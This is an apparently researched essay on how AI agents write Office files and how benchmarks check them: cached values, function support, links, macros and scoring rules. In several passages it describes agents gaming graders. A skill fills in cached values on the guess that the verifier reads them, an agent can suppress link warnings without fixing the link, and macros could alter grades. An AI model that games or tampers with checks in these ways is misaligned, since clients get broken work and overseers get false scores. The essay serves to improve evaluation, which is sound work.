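The simplest way to make a number appear in every program is to write the number itself instead of a formula. *HybridCUA* (2026), a system for agents that combine clicking with commands, tells its agent to do this when it edits spreadsheets, because openpyxl saves formulas without cached values. The agent calculates each profit in Python, as sales minus costs, and writes the result as a plain number. Every preview and Python reader then shows the right profit, but it won't update when the client corrects a sales figure.

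Anthropic's spreadsheet instructions for Claude, *XLSX*, take the opposite position and require formulas instead of fixed results, so that the sheet updates when its inputs change. The spreadsheet instructions in *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, recommend plain numbers if the grader will read stored values, but forbid silently replacing formulas that the user asked the agent to fix. One of the skills recorded in *SkillFlow* keeps the formulas and inserts results computed in Python as cached values, on the assumption that "the verifier likely uses" data_only=True. If the Python calculation is wrong, the grader could see one number and the client a different one after Excel recalculates.

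It is better to have a spreadsheet program calculate the results. Nous Research's *finance excel author*, a set of instructions for agents that build financial models, has the agent run the finished workbook through LibreOffice before delivery to store the results alongside the formulas. Anthropic requires this step for every workbook with formulas and provides a script that recalculates the file and lists any errors. The script exits normally even if it finds formula errors, so an agent has to read the report rather than rely on the exit code. Anthropic also warns that a clean report doesn't prove the formulas are correct, since a SUM that misses the last row produces no error.

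A grader can also recalculate the workbook before checking it. *SheetAlign* (2026), a study of spreadsheet agents, recalculates each workbook in Excel on Windows before its final evaluation, then compares the cells with a reference workbook, so an agent can't lose points for a missing cached value. It uses Excel only for this final evaluation, not during training.

### Functions that one program lacks

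Recalculating a file in LibreOffice can introduce errors, because LibreOffice supports fewer functions than Excel. Anthropic warns in its instructions that if LibreOffice can't evaluate a formula, it writes the error #NAME? into the file that the agent delivers. Anthropic therefore recommends functions from Excel 2007 or earlier, such as INDEX and MATCH. It forbids XLOOKUP, a newer function that finds a value in a table, because the version of LibreOffice that Claude uses can't evaluate it.

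Newer versions can calculate functions such as FILTER and UNIQUE, but another fault may then go unnoticed. These functions return a whole list, which Excel spreads over the neighboring cells. A workbook written by openpyxl lacks the information needed to do this, so only the first cell gets a value. If five customers have overdue invoices, the sheet may show only one, and Anthropic's script will report zero errors.

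Excel can also show #NAME? for a function that it supports. In the file, most functions added since Excel 2010 need a prefix that users never see. For example, Excel displays the standard deviation function as STDEV.S but stores it as _xlfn.STDEV.S. An agent that copies the name from Excel's formula bar into a Python script will leave out the prefix. According to XlsxWriter's documentation, the file must also use English function names and commas between arguments, whatever language the client uses. A French user types SOMME instead of SUM, but if a script writes SOMME to the file, Excel gives an error when it loads the workbook.

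Excel automatically translates function names but not quoted text in a formula. The formula =TEXT(A1,"yyyy") extracts the year from a date on an English-language computer. German Excel uses "JJJJ" for the year, so a client in Berlin may see the letters "yyyy" where the agent saw 2026.

Whether using a new function is a mistake depends on the client's version of Excel. XLOOKUP works in Microsoft 365 but not in Excel 2019. A client with Excel 2019 will see the stored result at first and an error after the next recalculation. A grader that uses an old version of LibreOffice would see the error immediately and could fail a workbook that works for a client with Microsoft 365. *MKA*'s instructions don't cover this case. A careful grader would check a list of the functions that the client's version of Excel supports before blaming the agent for a #NAME? error.

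Google Sheets has its own functions, such as GOOGLEFINANCE, which looks up share prices. When a user downloads a sheet that uses GOOGLEFINANCE as an Excel file, Google replaces the formula with one that always returns the last result, so the price looks right on the day of delivery but never updates.

### Is one page over the limit a pass?

*MKA*'s grader passes a Word document that is exactly one page over the limit when opened in LibreOffice. The instructions call this a "borderline pass", because LibreOffice's font metrics and line spacing differ from Word's and may have added the page. PDFs get no such allowance, since their page count is fixed.

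The reason is sound, but *MKA* gives no measurements to support an allowance of exactly one page, and a fixed allowance doesn't suit documents of different lengths. Suppose LibreOffice needs 2 percent more room than Word:

- A one-page memo will spill onto a second page only if it fills at least 98 percent of the first. If the second page is half full, LibreOffice can't be the reason, but the rule still passes the memo.
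- A 20-page report will be 0.4 pages longer. It will gain a page about 40 percent of the time, and the rule handles this well.
- A report that completely fills 100 pages in Word will come to 102 in LibreOffice. It meets a 100-page limit, but the rule fails it.

So the rule is too generous for short documents, where page limits often matter most, and too strict for very long ones. It also works in only one direction. If a document just fits in LibreOffice, the grader will pass it without any sign that the result was close, even though the document may run over in Word, for example because the client's computer lacks a font.

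Measuring the overflow would be fairer than counting pages. A rendering difference can explain three lines on the last page, but not half a page in a short memo. The grader should first check for substituted fonts, which can lengthen a document by much more than 2 percent. Opening the document in Word would settle close cases. The page count that Word usually saves in a document's properties can't replace this check, because it stays the same when an agent edits the file with Python.

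A wide spreadsheet table may not fit on a PDF page, and *MKA* warns that the conversion can silently cut it off. The grader therefore also exports each sheet as comma-separated text, which contains every column. This is the right approach when the client will scroll through the sheet in Excel. If the task asked for something to print, though, columns missing from the PDF could be a fault, because the agent should have set the page width.

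### Slides, charts and diagrams

PowerPoint can shrink text to fit its box, and it stores the amount of shrinking in the file. A script that turns this feature on with python-pptx doesn't calculate that amount, and PowerPoint typically doesn't either until someone edits the text. The client may therefore open the deck and see words running off the bottom of a box. LibreOffice can shrink the text as it draws the slide, so an agent or grader that checks the deck there will see text that fits.

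A chart is also stored as a set of instructions, including the numbers, chart type and formatting, which each program draws in its own way. Axis limits can differ if the agent left them on automatic, and labels that fit in PowerPoint may overlap in Keynote, Apple's presentation program. Some programs don't support newer chart types, such as waterfall charts, which show how gains and losses lead to a total and first appeared in Office 2016. These programs may show a message that the chart isn't available. An agent could insert the chart as a picture so that it looks the same everywhere, but then the client couldn't correct the numbers.

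A file with SmartArt, Office's feature for organization charts and similar diagrams, usually contains both the diagram's data and a finished drawing of it, which works much like a cached value. If an agent changes a manager's name in the data but not in the drawing, a program that relies on the drawing will still show the old name. Google Slides and Keynote may also convert the diagram to ordinary shapes, which look similar but no longer rearrange automatically when the client adds a person.

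Animations disappear when a grader converts a deck to PDF. Suppose a slide first shows last year's chart and then replaces it with this year's in the same place. The PDF shows the two charts on top of each other, and a grader that sees only the PDF may mark them as overlapping, although the client would see them one after the other. The PDF would look the same if the agent had put the animations in the wrong order.

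## When do external links and macros make a deliverable unusable?

A workbook can take its numbers from another workbook, a slide deck can play a video stored in another folder, and either can contain a macro, a small program that runs inside Office. If the client can't reach the linked file, or Office blocks the macro, part of the deliverable stops working even though the file itself is valid.

### How one file refers to another

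The formula =SUM([Budget.xlsx]Annual!C10:C25) adds cells from another workbook. When that workbook is closed, the formula also shows its full path, such as C:\Reports\, according to Microsoft's *Create workbook links*. Inside the package, the formula identifies the source workbook only by a number in brackets, such as [1]. A separate part for each source workbook stores its sheet names and copies of the values that the formulas use, and a relationship gives the workbook's location.

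Microsoft's *Description of workbook link management and storage in Excel* explains that how Excel stores the location of a linked workbook depends on where that workbook is. If the source is in the same folder or a subfolder, Excel stores a relative path, so the link still works after someone moves both files together. If the source is on another drive, Excel stores the full path, and the link works only on computers that can reach that drive. The formula bar can display a full path even when the file stores only a name, so it doesn't show which kind of path the file contains.

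A data connection contains instructions for fetching data, such as a database address and a query. The worksheet keeps the rows from the last refresh, so the client can read them without access to the database but can't update them.

A slide deck can either embed pictures and videos or link to them. A linked picture usually leaves an empty frame if its file is missing. A missing video is harder to notice because the deck normally contains a still image from it, so the slide looks complete until someone presses play. A grader that converts the deck to PDF will see only the still image. A chart linked to a missing workbook still shows its last values, but the client can't edit its data.

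### A link into the agent's sandbox

Suppose a client sends an agent a workbook of exchange rates, rates.xlsx, and asks for a quotation in euros. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that exists only for the task. It builds quote.xlsx, in which cell B5 multiplies a price of 1,000 dollars by a rate of 0.90 from /workspace/inputs/rates.xlsx. The result, 900, is correct. The agent delivers only quote.xlsx, and the client downloads it:

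1. Excel opens the workbook in Protected View, and B5 shows the cached value, 900.
2. The client clicks Enable Editing. Excel may show a bar with the message "Automatic update of links has been disabled", which Better Solutions' *External Links* describes, or a dialog about links to external sources "that could be unsafe", which University of South Dakota's *Message When Opening Excel Spreadsheet* quotes for its staff and students.
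3. If the client clicks Don't Update, B5 still shows 900.
4. If the client clicks Update, Excel looks for a folder that exists only in the sandbox and reports that it can't update some of the links. B5 normally still shows 900.

In this case the client can repair the link by using Excel's Change Source command to select their own copy of rates.xlsx. If the agent had put its calculations in a second workbook and never delivered it, the client would have the result but no way to check or update it.

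The 900 remains because Excel saves the values of external links by default. O'Reilly's *Programming Excel with VBA and .NET* describes a property that turns this off. If a Python script writes the formula without a saved value, the client will probably see an error such as #REF!.

Even stored values may change when Excel opens a workbook. Microsoft's *External links may be calculated when you open a workbook* warns that Excel may recalculate links in a workbook last saved in an earlier version, and explains how to fix links whose source is missing. Both openpyxl and XlsxWriter give their workbooks a version number from Excel 2007, so Excel may treat an agent's new file as one from an earlier version and recalculate its links.

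None of this is visible to most graders:

| Who opens quote.xlsx | Is rates.xlsx at the stored path? | What B5 shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, checking its work | Yes | 900, and updating works |
| A grader in the same sandbox | Yes | 900, and updating works |
| A grader with only the delivered file | No | 900, from the cached value |
| The client, in Protected View | No | 900, from the cached value |
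| The client, after clicking Update | No | Usually 900, after an error message |

Using a separate sandbox for the grader may not expose the fault, because headless conversion has no window to show a warning. In *MKA*, the grader finds the delivered files in /workspace. If an agent had also worked in a folder with that name, a full-path link between two of its deliverables could work for the grader but fail for every client.

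An agent can hide the warning without fixing the link, because Excel lets an author set a workbook not to refresh its links or ask about them. Microsoft's *Manage workbook links* cautions that users then "will not know that the data is out of date". A grader that penalized only the warning would reward this setting.

The Break Links command replaces each linked formula with its current value, and the user can't undo it. But it may not remove every link. *Excel tip of the week 387*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains that the command changes only formulas, so a named range that refers to another workbook remains. The client could then have a fixed 900 and still get the warning.

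Microsoft also planned to stop Excel from refreshing links to file types that its security settings block. Existing links would keep their last value, and new ones would show #BLOCKED. Microsoft's *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* gives a start date of October 2025, but Microsoft put the change on hold that November, according to its notice to administrators under the same title (2025).

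### Listing external links without Excel

A verifier can find most links by reading the relationship files in the package. This Python script prints every relationship whose target is outside the file:

```
import zipfile
from lxml import etree

with zipfile.ZipFile("quote.xlsx") as package:
    for name in package.namelist():
        if name.endswith(".rels"):
            for rel in etree.fromstring(package.read(name)):
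                if rel.get("TargetMode") == "External":
                    print(name, rel.get("Type"), rel.get("Target"))
```

For quote.xlsx, the script prints one line, with a type ending in externalLinkPath and a target ending in /workspace/inputs/rates.xlsx. It also works on Word documents and slide decks.

The verifier has to check a link's type and target before rejecting it. A path under /workspace or /tmp is almost certainly a mistake. An https address is often an ordinary hyperlink, and many Word documents contain a harmless reference to their template. A rule against all external relationships would reject a report because a footnote links to a website.

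The script can find links more easily than users can. Microsoft says Excel has no automatic way to find them all and tells users to check formulas, defined names, shapes, chart titles and chart data. In the package, Excel records all of these links through the same kind of relationship. But the script misses database connections, which are stored in xl/connections.xml, and imports made with Power Query, Excel's data-import tool, which encodes the file paths it stores. It also misses web addresses in formulas, such as those using the IMAGE function. A thorough verifier needs a separate search for each of these.

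Agents can also damage links that already work. The openpyxl library keeps links to other workbooks by default, according to its documentation, but a user reported in *openpyxl save corrupts simple xlsx workbook with external link* that simply loading and saving a workbook had corrupted it. After Excel repaired the file, the formula referred to "RecoveredExternalLink1", and the user had to point it back to the right workbook. A library can also keep a link's target but drop the stored values, according to losLab, which sells a spreadsheet library. A script that checks only relationships would miss this loss.

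### Macro formats and mismatched extensions

Office macros are usually written in VBA, Microsoft's programming language for Office. An .xlsm workbook can store VBA code but an .xlsx workbook can't, according to Microsoft's *XML file name extension reference for Office*. The macro-enabled formats for Word and PowerPoint are .docm and .pptm. The file package holds the code in a binary part called vbaProject.bin.

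Because the content-types list has to match the extension, renaming a file doesn't convert it. openpyxl has an option, keep_vba, that preserves existing macros and also declares the workbook as macro-enabled. An agent has to choose the option and the extension together:

| Original file | keep_vba | Saved as | Result in Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| .xlsx | Off | .xlsx | Opens |
| .xlsx | Off | .xlsm | Does not open |
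| .xlsx | On | .xlsx | Does not open |
| .xlsm | Off | .xlsm | Does not open |
| .xlsm | Off | .xlsx | Opens, but the macros are gone |
| .xlsm | On | .xlsm | Usually opens with its macros |

openpyxl's documentation warns about the two cases in which a workbook without macros ends up as .xlsm. Kmhor (2022) ran into the case with keep_vba on and an .xlsx extension. The script had used the option on macro-free workbooks for some time before Excel stopped opening the results, and Kmhor couldn't explain why the failures began when they did. A reply promised that openpyxl 3.2 would choose the format from the extension.

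Saving a macro-enabled workbook with keep_vba on can still damage it. *Saved .xslm file must be repaired to open* (Yee, 2018) describes a workbook with radio buttons on many sheets. After Yee saved it with keep_vba on, Excel showed a repair prompt and removed drawings, and half of the sheets lost their buttons. In *Custom Document Properties can create invalid files*, Lorenzo loaded and saved an .xlsm file without editing it and got a corrupted copy. This still happened after Lorenzo deleted the macros and sheets from the original, so the macros were probably not the cause.

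python-docx won't load a .docm file, while python-pptx loads a .pptm file and writes its macros back unchanged. LibreOffice can keep VBA code if it saves in a macro-enabled format, but converting an .xlsm workbook to .xlsx discards the code. An agent that recalculates a client's workbook through this conversion could return correct totals but broken macro buttons.

### How Office blocks macros from the internet

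Windows adds a label called the Mark of the Web to files that come from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. Office uses this label to decide whether to open a file in Protected View and whether to run its macros. Protected View alone is not a fault in the deliverable, because it also applies to sound files without macros.

Clicking Enable Editing ends Protected View but doesn't start the macros. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office runs the macros if the file is in a folder that the user or company has marked as trusted, or if they are digitally signed by a publisher the computer trusts. Otherwise it checks the company's policies, and then whether the user had enabled the file's macros before the current rules took effect. If none of these allows the macros, Office blocks them and shows a "Security Risk"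 banner.

Older versions of the banner had an Enable Content button, but this one has only a link to more information. To run the macros, the client has to find the file in Windows, open its Properties, select Unblock and open the file again. This works only if no company policy or Office security setting blocks macros.

Microsoft introduced this default between April 2022 and January 2023 for Excel, Word and PowerPoint on Windows. It doesn't apply to Office on a Mac, a phone or the web, although the web version can't run VBA macros anyway. A workbook has the mark if the client receives it by email, but not if the OneDrive sync program downloads it. Two clients with the same version of Excel can therefore get different results from identical files.

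Windows stores the Mark of the Web alongside the file's contents, so a verifier can't find it by unzipping the file. A grader's copy will usually lack it. To see what a client would see, a tester has to add the mark on a Windows computer before opening the file in Office.

Whether blocked macros make a workbook unusable depends on what the macros do. The client can still read and edit the figures if a macro only prints a report. But if the total depends on a function written in VBA, the client will see the cached value at first, then #NAME? once Excel recalculates it.

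### Is the link or macro a fault?

If the client asked for a macro, an .xlsx file without one is incomplete, even if its figures are good. The agent should deliver an .xlsm file with instructions for unblocking it, and the grader should run the macro in Office. LibreOffice supports only part of VBA, so a failure there may not be the agent's fault. The warning about macros from the internet shouldn't count against the agent, since nearly every client who asks for a macro by email will see it.

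An edit should preserve existing macros, like the protected content in Wu and Wu's tasks. A verifier can compare vbaProject.bin before and after the edit, since a Python library normally copies it byte for byte. But Excel may rewrite that part when it saves, so if the two versions differ, the verifier should compare the code itself before rejecting the file. The verifier should also check that any buttons are still there.

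An unrequested macro is much harder to justify. If ordinary formulas could do the same job, the agent has given the client a security warning and possibly a blocked file for no benefit.

Whether an external link is usable depends mainly on whether the client can reach its source. Suppose a finance team asks for a monthly summary that reads sales from a workbook on its own server. A live link is better than a pasted total, which would be out of date by the next month. But that server doesn't exist in the agent's sandbox, so a grader there would see a broken link even though it works for the client. The verifier should compare the link's target with the locations named in the task. When the task doesn't ask for a link, the agent can copy the source data into a sheet of the same workbook, which keeps the formulas live without requiring another file. A gate like the one in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*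 would be too severe if applied to every external link, because some clients need them and some broken ones leave all the figures readable.

At least one benchmark, *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), has explicit rules on external links and macros. It had agents build 101 financial workbooks and graded them with a rubric of 129 criteria. The agents received house standards that prohibited links to other workbooks unless the instructions required them. Agents also had to disclose any macros on the cover sheet and explain why Excel's built-in features couldn't do the job.

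The penalties are small. Under the published weights, an unneeded external link removes about 0.4 percent of the score, compared with about 10 percent for a wrong final calculation. The link criterion has a reduced weight because an agent can largely satisfy it by leaving the input workbook unchanged. Failing to disclose a macro also removes about 0.4 percent, but only in tasks where the task writer decided beforehand that the macro criteria apply. In other tasks, an agent could add an unrequested macro and lose nothing under those criteria. The judge, a language model, reads the workbooks through openpyxl, so it can find a link in a formula but not the warning that the client sees.

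Poeltl and colleagues found that the agents' workbooks rarely contained external links. However, the house standards told the agents to avoid them, and the tasks supplied their data in a single input workbook. Agents that receive a folder of related files and no such instructions may use links more often.

Other benchmarks give agents little reason to handle macros well. *WordEval* (2026), a test of Word editing, excludes embedded objects from other programs and the writing of macros, which it calls "program editing, not document editing". *D-Skill* (2026) uses a strong model to write instructions for a weaker one. Its best-scoring instructions for a version of SpreadsheetBench rule out VBA for any task the agent can solve without it. That suits a benchmark that grades the resulting cell values, but a client who wanted a button to repeat the job every month would have to ask again.

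## How should a file that does not open be scored?

If a verifier finds that Excel can't open an agent's workbook, a gate sets the whole score to zero. A weighted item removes a fixed share of the points, and a deduction removes an amount that depends on how hard the file is to repair. A benchmark can also leave the content score unchanged and report separately whether the file opened. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two agents, even if everyone agrees on which files are broken.

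### The gate in OmegaUse-OfficeVal

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, which researchers at the Chinese company Baidu released in July 2026, has 100 office tasks and a strict gate. The score for each task is:

```
score = U × max(0, S) / M
```

U is the product of the task's usability checks. Each check counts as 1 if the file passes and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the score zero. S is the total for the work itself. A file earns 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it meets and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each kind of unintended damage, depending on how hard the damage would be for a person to repair. The formula counts a negative S as zero. M is the most points a file can earn.

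For example, if a task offers 40 points and an agent earns 32 but loses 3 for a damaged table, the score is 29/40, or 72.5 percent. If the file fails one usability check, the score is zero.

The benchmark has 219 usability checks. According to an appendix, they test whether the file has the right format, opens "normally", has no severe corruption of its content or layout, and remains editable. The appendix doesn't name the program used to test opening. The experiment settings list LibreOffice 24.2 on Ubuntu Linux, but only as part of the agents' working environment. If the verifiers also use LibreOffice, the document with the renamed prefix would pass the gate, even though Word can't open it.

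The share of zero scores does not measure the share of broken files. Qwen3.7-Plus scored zero on 38 percent of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 50 percent and MiniMax M3 on 51 percent. But the human baseline also scored zero on 29 percent, and it is very unlikely that so many of those files failed to open. At least two people did each task, an expert checked every submission and returned unsatisfactory ones for revision, and the baseline used the higher-scoring result.

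A file can open normally and still score zero if it fails a usability check on layout or editing, or meets none of the task's requirements. Penalties can also cancel out the points. If an agent earns 10 points but loses 13 for damage, the total is −3, which the formula counts as zero. Such totals are plausible because scores were low, averaging 17.91 out of 100 for the best model and 27.79 for the human baseline. The published results don't separate these causes, so they don't show how often files failed to open.

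### Ten points out of 100

In the easy tasks of OfficeEditBench, Wu and Wu give 10 points for a readable file, 10 for an intact structure, 70 for the requested change and 10 for leaving everything else alone. An unreadable file loses all 100 points, not just the 10 for readability, because the checker can't look for the requested change in a file it can't load.

The 10-point weight therefore matters only if one program tests whether the file opens and a more lenient one reads the content. If the benchmark tested opening in Excel and read the content with openpyxl, a workbook that only openpyxl could load might still score 90. OfficeEditBench doesn't test opening in Excel, so the same workbook could score 100.

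A readable file can also lose points for content that the checker never examined. In 19 of Doubao's 20 easy slide decks, the structure no longer matched the original, so the checker also recorded the requested change and the rest of the deck as failed. Each of these decks scored 10, although Wu and Wu say it is unknown whether that content was correct.

This rule had a large effect on Doubao's result. Doubao averaged 14.5 on the slide tasks and 99.5 on the spreadsheet tasks, which gave it 63.6 over all 50 easy tasks. If the 19 decks had lost only the 10 points for structure, the overall average would have been 94. A checker should record tests that it couldn't run as "not tested" rather than "failed", even if they earn no points.

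*MKA* is much more lenient. When there is no file, its language-model grader fails the criteria that require a document but still gives credit for correct content in the agent's chat message. The same attempt would score zero under a gate.

### One broken workbook under each rule

A cap is a compromise between a gate and a deduction. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, caps a run's score, for example at 0.60, if the code lacks an essential property. It reserves gates for conditions that the software's maintainers would never waive, such as leaving their existing tests untouched.

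A large enough deduction has the same effect as a gate. *Bank-World* (2026) scores agents on banking work from 0 to 1. In its single-turn tasks, the software subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to zero.

In this invented example, Workbook A has 80 percent correct content, but Excel can't open it. Workbook B has 65 percent correct content but opens normally. When calculating deductions, the content is worth 40 points in total.

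| Rule | Workbook A | Workbook B |
|---|---|---|
| No check on opening | 80 | 65 |
| Gate | 0 | 65 |
| Cap of 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Weighted item, 10 of 100 points | 72 | 68.5 |
| Deduction of 1 point for an easy repair | 77.5 | 65 |
| Deduction of 5 points for a hard repair | 67.5 | 65 |
| Separate report | 80, does not open | 65, opens |

Workbook B wins only under the gate and the cap. The weighted rule gives 10 points for opening and 90 for content, so A earns 72 and B earns 68.5 (58.5 for content plus 10 for opening). B would win under this rule if opening were worth more than about 13 percent of the points. Most clients would prefer B because they could read it and correct the mistakes.

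### Is a zero too harsh?

The main argument for a gate is that the client can't use a file that doesn't open. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, applies similar reasoning to errors in content. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and any other answer scores between 0.40 and 1. *KWBench* argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well the accompanying text reads, and that partial credit "rewards fluency while obscuring that the work product is incorrect".

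Gates also prevent an agent from earning credit for work that only looks close to correct. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent writes instructions for a machine tool. The instructions must pass a collision test before the agent earns any points for the shape of the finished part, because a nearly perfect shape is worthless if making it would crash the tool.

A wrong discount rate can lead the client to a bad decision without any warning, whereas a client who can't open a workbook knows at once that something is wrong and can ask for another. So the case for a gate is stronger for dangerous errors in content than for files that won't open. But a client who discovers minutes before a meeting that the file won't open may not have time to get a replacement.

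The main argument against a gate is that a small fault may take only a minute to repair. Microsoft's *Open a document after a file corruption error* tells users to find the file in Office's Open dialog, click the arrow beside the Open button and choose Open and Repair. In *Excel Workbooks.Open fails when file needs repair*, a user received workbooks from another company, and opening them caused a recovery prompt. The repair log listed a drawing and the data the user needed was unaffected, but a gate would have given every workbook a zero.

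Even after clicking the repair button, a client may have to read all of a 40-page report to be sure that nothing is missing, although Word can list the repairs it made. Many clients also don't know about the repair command, or won't trust a file that Office has flagged as damaged.

Another objection to zeros is that they hide what an agent can do. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8 percent of runs, so an all-or-nothing score would have made them look almost equally bad. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2 and 40.0 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead. Giving a zero only to files that don't open would hide much less. If 4 percent of files fail and their content is about as good as the rest, the zeros lower the average by about 4 percent of its value.

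Giving a zero to a file that does not open can also hide an agent's other weaknesses. In *Mind the Gap*, crashed programs accounted for about half of the points Claude Opus 4.7 lost when it had a single attempt at writing code. Codex, which could run and correct its code, rarely crashed but lost more points to wrong details such as colors and chart layouts. *Mind the Gap* explains that such errors become visible once the crashes are gone. Similarly, a developer who fixes an agent's file-writing code may discover mistakes that the zeros had hidden.

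A benchmark can avoid most of this problem by publishing both scores. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 11 professional projects, each with many stages. A fatal gate sets a project's final score to zero, but the paper also reports separate scores for qualities such as correctness, completeness and usability, calculated before the gate applies. For office files, similar reporting could show a developer that an agent's analysis is good but that it saves workbooks incorrectly.

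For the main score, a gate is reasonable if the client's application can't open the file or if a repair removes content that the client asked for. If the client sees a repair prompt but the repair keeps everything, a cap or deduction is fairer. When a task requires several files, the gate can apply to just the broken file's share of the points, since a client who can't open the slides can still read the report.

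### What the check's own mistakes cost

A gate makes mistakes by the check itself more serious. In another invented example, agents deliver 1,000 workbooks, of which 40 are unusable in Excel. A lenient check loads each one with openpyxl, and a native check opens each one in Excel.

| | Lenient check | Native check |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable and rejected | 10 | 38 |
| Unusable but accepted (false acceptances) | 30 | 2 |
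| Usable and accepted | 955 | 950 |
| Usable but rejected (false rejections) | 5 | 10 |

The lenient check classifies 965 files correctly, or 96.5 percent, but a check that accepted every file would classify 960 correctly. It is more useful to know that the lenient check misses 30 of the 40 unusable files, while the native check misses two. A benchmark should therefore report false acceptances as a share of unusable files and false rejections as a share of usable ones.

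The native check has more false rejections in this example because Excel sometimes takes too long to start. If the files' content would earn 70 points on average, the lenient check's 30 false acceptances raise the overall average by 2.1 points under a gate, and the native check's 10 false rejections lower it by 0.7. If opening were instead a weighted item worth 10 points, the same mistakes would change the average by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

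Reopening rejected files on a fresh machine would correct most of the false rejections caused by slow starts. The benchmark should do this for every agent and record both results, because a file that opens only on the second attempt may still be faulty.

### A check in seven stages

A verifier can first run the quick tests, which check the levels of validity that don't require Office, and then start Office only for files that might open.

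| Stage | What the verifier does | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Confirms that the file exists and that its ZIP archive is complete | Reject a missing or empty file; record other faults |
| Package | Checks content types, relationships and namespace prefixes | Record the fault and continue |
| Schema | Runs the Open XML SDK validator for the client's version of Office | Record the errors and continue |
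| Native opening | Opens a copy in Word, Excel or PowerPoint and watches for prompts | Apply the gate, or a cap if a repair loses nothing |
| Recalculation | Recalculates the workbook and looks for errors and changed totals | Score the results as content |
| Rendering | Uses Office to export the pages to PDF | Give the images to the grader |
| Saving again | Makes a small edit, saves a new copy and reopens it | Deduct points, or apply the gate if the task requires an editable file |

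Package and schema faults shouldn't cause a rejection by themselves, because validators also report errors in some files that Office opens. *Bank-World* distinguishes authoritative checks, whose failure makes a criterion fail, from diagnostic checks, which only supply evidence. In a staged check, opening the file in its native application is authoritative and schema validation is diagnostic. If Word can't open a document, the validator's report may explain why.

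**Detecting prompts in Excel.** A verifier should always specify normal mode when it opens a file in Excel. Microsoft's *Workbooks.Open Method* explains that if a script doesn't choose a mode and Excel stops working while opening a file, the next attempt uses a safer mode and the one after that tries to recover the data. A retry could then succeed even though the file has the same fault. Repair mode can't be used to detect faults because, according to HansVogelaar (2025) in *Open and Repair Workbook*, Excel always reports in this mode that it found and repaired errors, even if there were none.

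When the user with the damaged workbooks tried to open them from a macro, Excel stopped with error 1004 instead of showing the prompt. That error suggests the file is faulty but doesn't prove it, because Microsoft's *Considerations for server-side Automation of Office* lists it among the common errors when a program controls Office on a server. The verifier can rule out a problem with the machine by opening a workbook known to be sound.

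**Detecting prompts in Word.** In *disable microsoft word show repairs dialog box*, user2104778 describes a script that processed thousands of documents but stopped whenever Word displayed a "Show Repairs" message. Turning off alerts and automatic repair didn't help. The solution was a different command for opening files, described in Microsoft's *Documents.OpenNoRepairDialog Method*. That command suits someone who only needs to process the documents, but a verifier that used it would miss the message that the client sees. A verifier should use the ordinary command while a second program looks for message windows, takes a screenshot and closes them.

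The result can also depend on how a program opens the file. vittala (2025), in *Open Word document with unreadable content with Word.Application.createDocument*, reports that Word offers to open a damaged document if the user chooses it from the File menu, but fails if an add-in opens it. After a failure, the verifier can retry in repair mode on a fresh copy. This shows whether Word can recover the document, and comparing the recovered text with the text in the package shows whether anything is missing. The original must stay unchanged. Evotec, which publishes tools for checking workbooks, recommends keeping inspection separate from repair so that an automated run can't silently rewrite the source file.

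Two of Excel's default settings can interfere with these tests. If a script doesn't specify how to handle external links, Excel displays a prompt, and a sound workbook can leave the verifier waiting until it times out. Microsoft also notes that macros are enabled by default when a program opens a workbook. An agent's file could therefore run code on the grading computer and perhaps change the grades. The verifier should turn macros off, unless the task requires one, and open each file on an isolated virtual machine.

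### Windows, licenses and Microsoft's advice

Microsoft doesn't recommend or support running Office on a server without a user present. Office is designed for someone at the screen to answer its messages, and Microsoft warns that careful programming can't entirely prevent an unattended program from waiting forever.

Microsoft sells a license for unattended use of Office, but it still provides the software "AS IS" and doesn't treat unexpected behavior as a defect, according to its *Considerations for unattended automation of Office*. Microsoft advises developers to detect messages that block the program, run each copy of Office on a separate virtual machine, and restart the program or machine when necessary. A verifier that opens one file at a time on a disposable machine can follow this advice more easily than a server that handles many users at once.

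According to Microsoft, the unattended license works only on Windows and covers one physical or virtual machine. Without it, an unattended program can open and print documents but can't edit and save them. A verifier without this license could therefore run the opening test normally and then fail every file at the save step.

The computing time is modest for a benchmark. At 20 seconds per file, one machine would process 1,000 files in about five and a half hours. Ten machines would take about 33 minutes but would need ten licenses. Training can involve far more attempts, and a million files would take more than 5,500 machine-hours.

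Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's online service for programmers, is an alternative to desktop Office for some stages. It can convert documents and calculate workbooks, and Microsoft recommends it for unattended use at high volume. But it can't replace the opening test for a client who uses desktop Word, since at least one document has opened in Microsoft's online version and failed on the desktop. Microsoft also suggests working with the XML directly, but that doesn't test whether a file opens.

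An Office update can change the results, so the benchmark should use a fixed version of Office and publish its number. It should also test files in the oldest version that the task says the client uses. If a file opens in the current version of Excel but not in Excel 2019, the benchmark should report both results, and whether the file passes the gate should depend on which version the client has.

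### Testing a random sample

If opening every file in Office is impractical, a benchmark can test a random sample. The sample has to include files that the lenient check accepted, because false acceptances can only be found among them. Wu and Wu propose a follow-up that would sample four accepted and four rejected results for each product in the easy and medium tasks. Reviewers would record the application and version they used, and the researchers would weight the results to represent all the files.

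In the invented example, the lenient check accepted 985 workbooks, 30 of them unusable. Opening 100 of the accepted workbooks in Excel would reveal about three unusable ones. Finding exactly three would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 84 unusable workbooks among the 985. Finding nine in a sample of 300 would narrow the interval to roughly 14 to 55. The 15 rejected workbooks are few enough to test individually.

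The sample's estimate is precise enough to show whether the lenient check has a serious problem, but not to separate two agents whose scores differ by a point. Agents also write files in different ways, so each agent needs its own sample. A sample doesn't identify which untested files are broken, so a benchmark that makes each file's score depend on whether it opens still has to open every file.

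## What happens when agents check or train on file validity?

A developer can tell an agent to check its files before delivery, or train it with rewards that depend on the files. Either way, the agent can only learn about faults that the checking program detects.

### GPT-5 and the black squares

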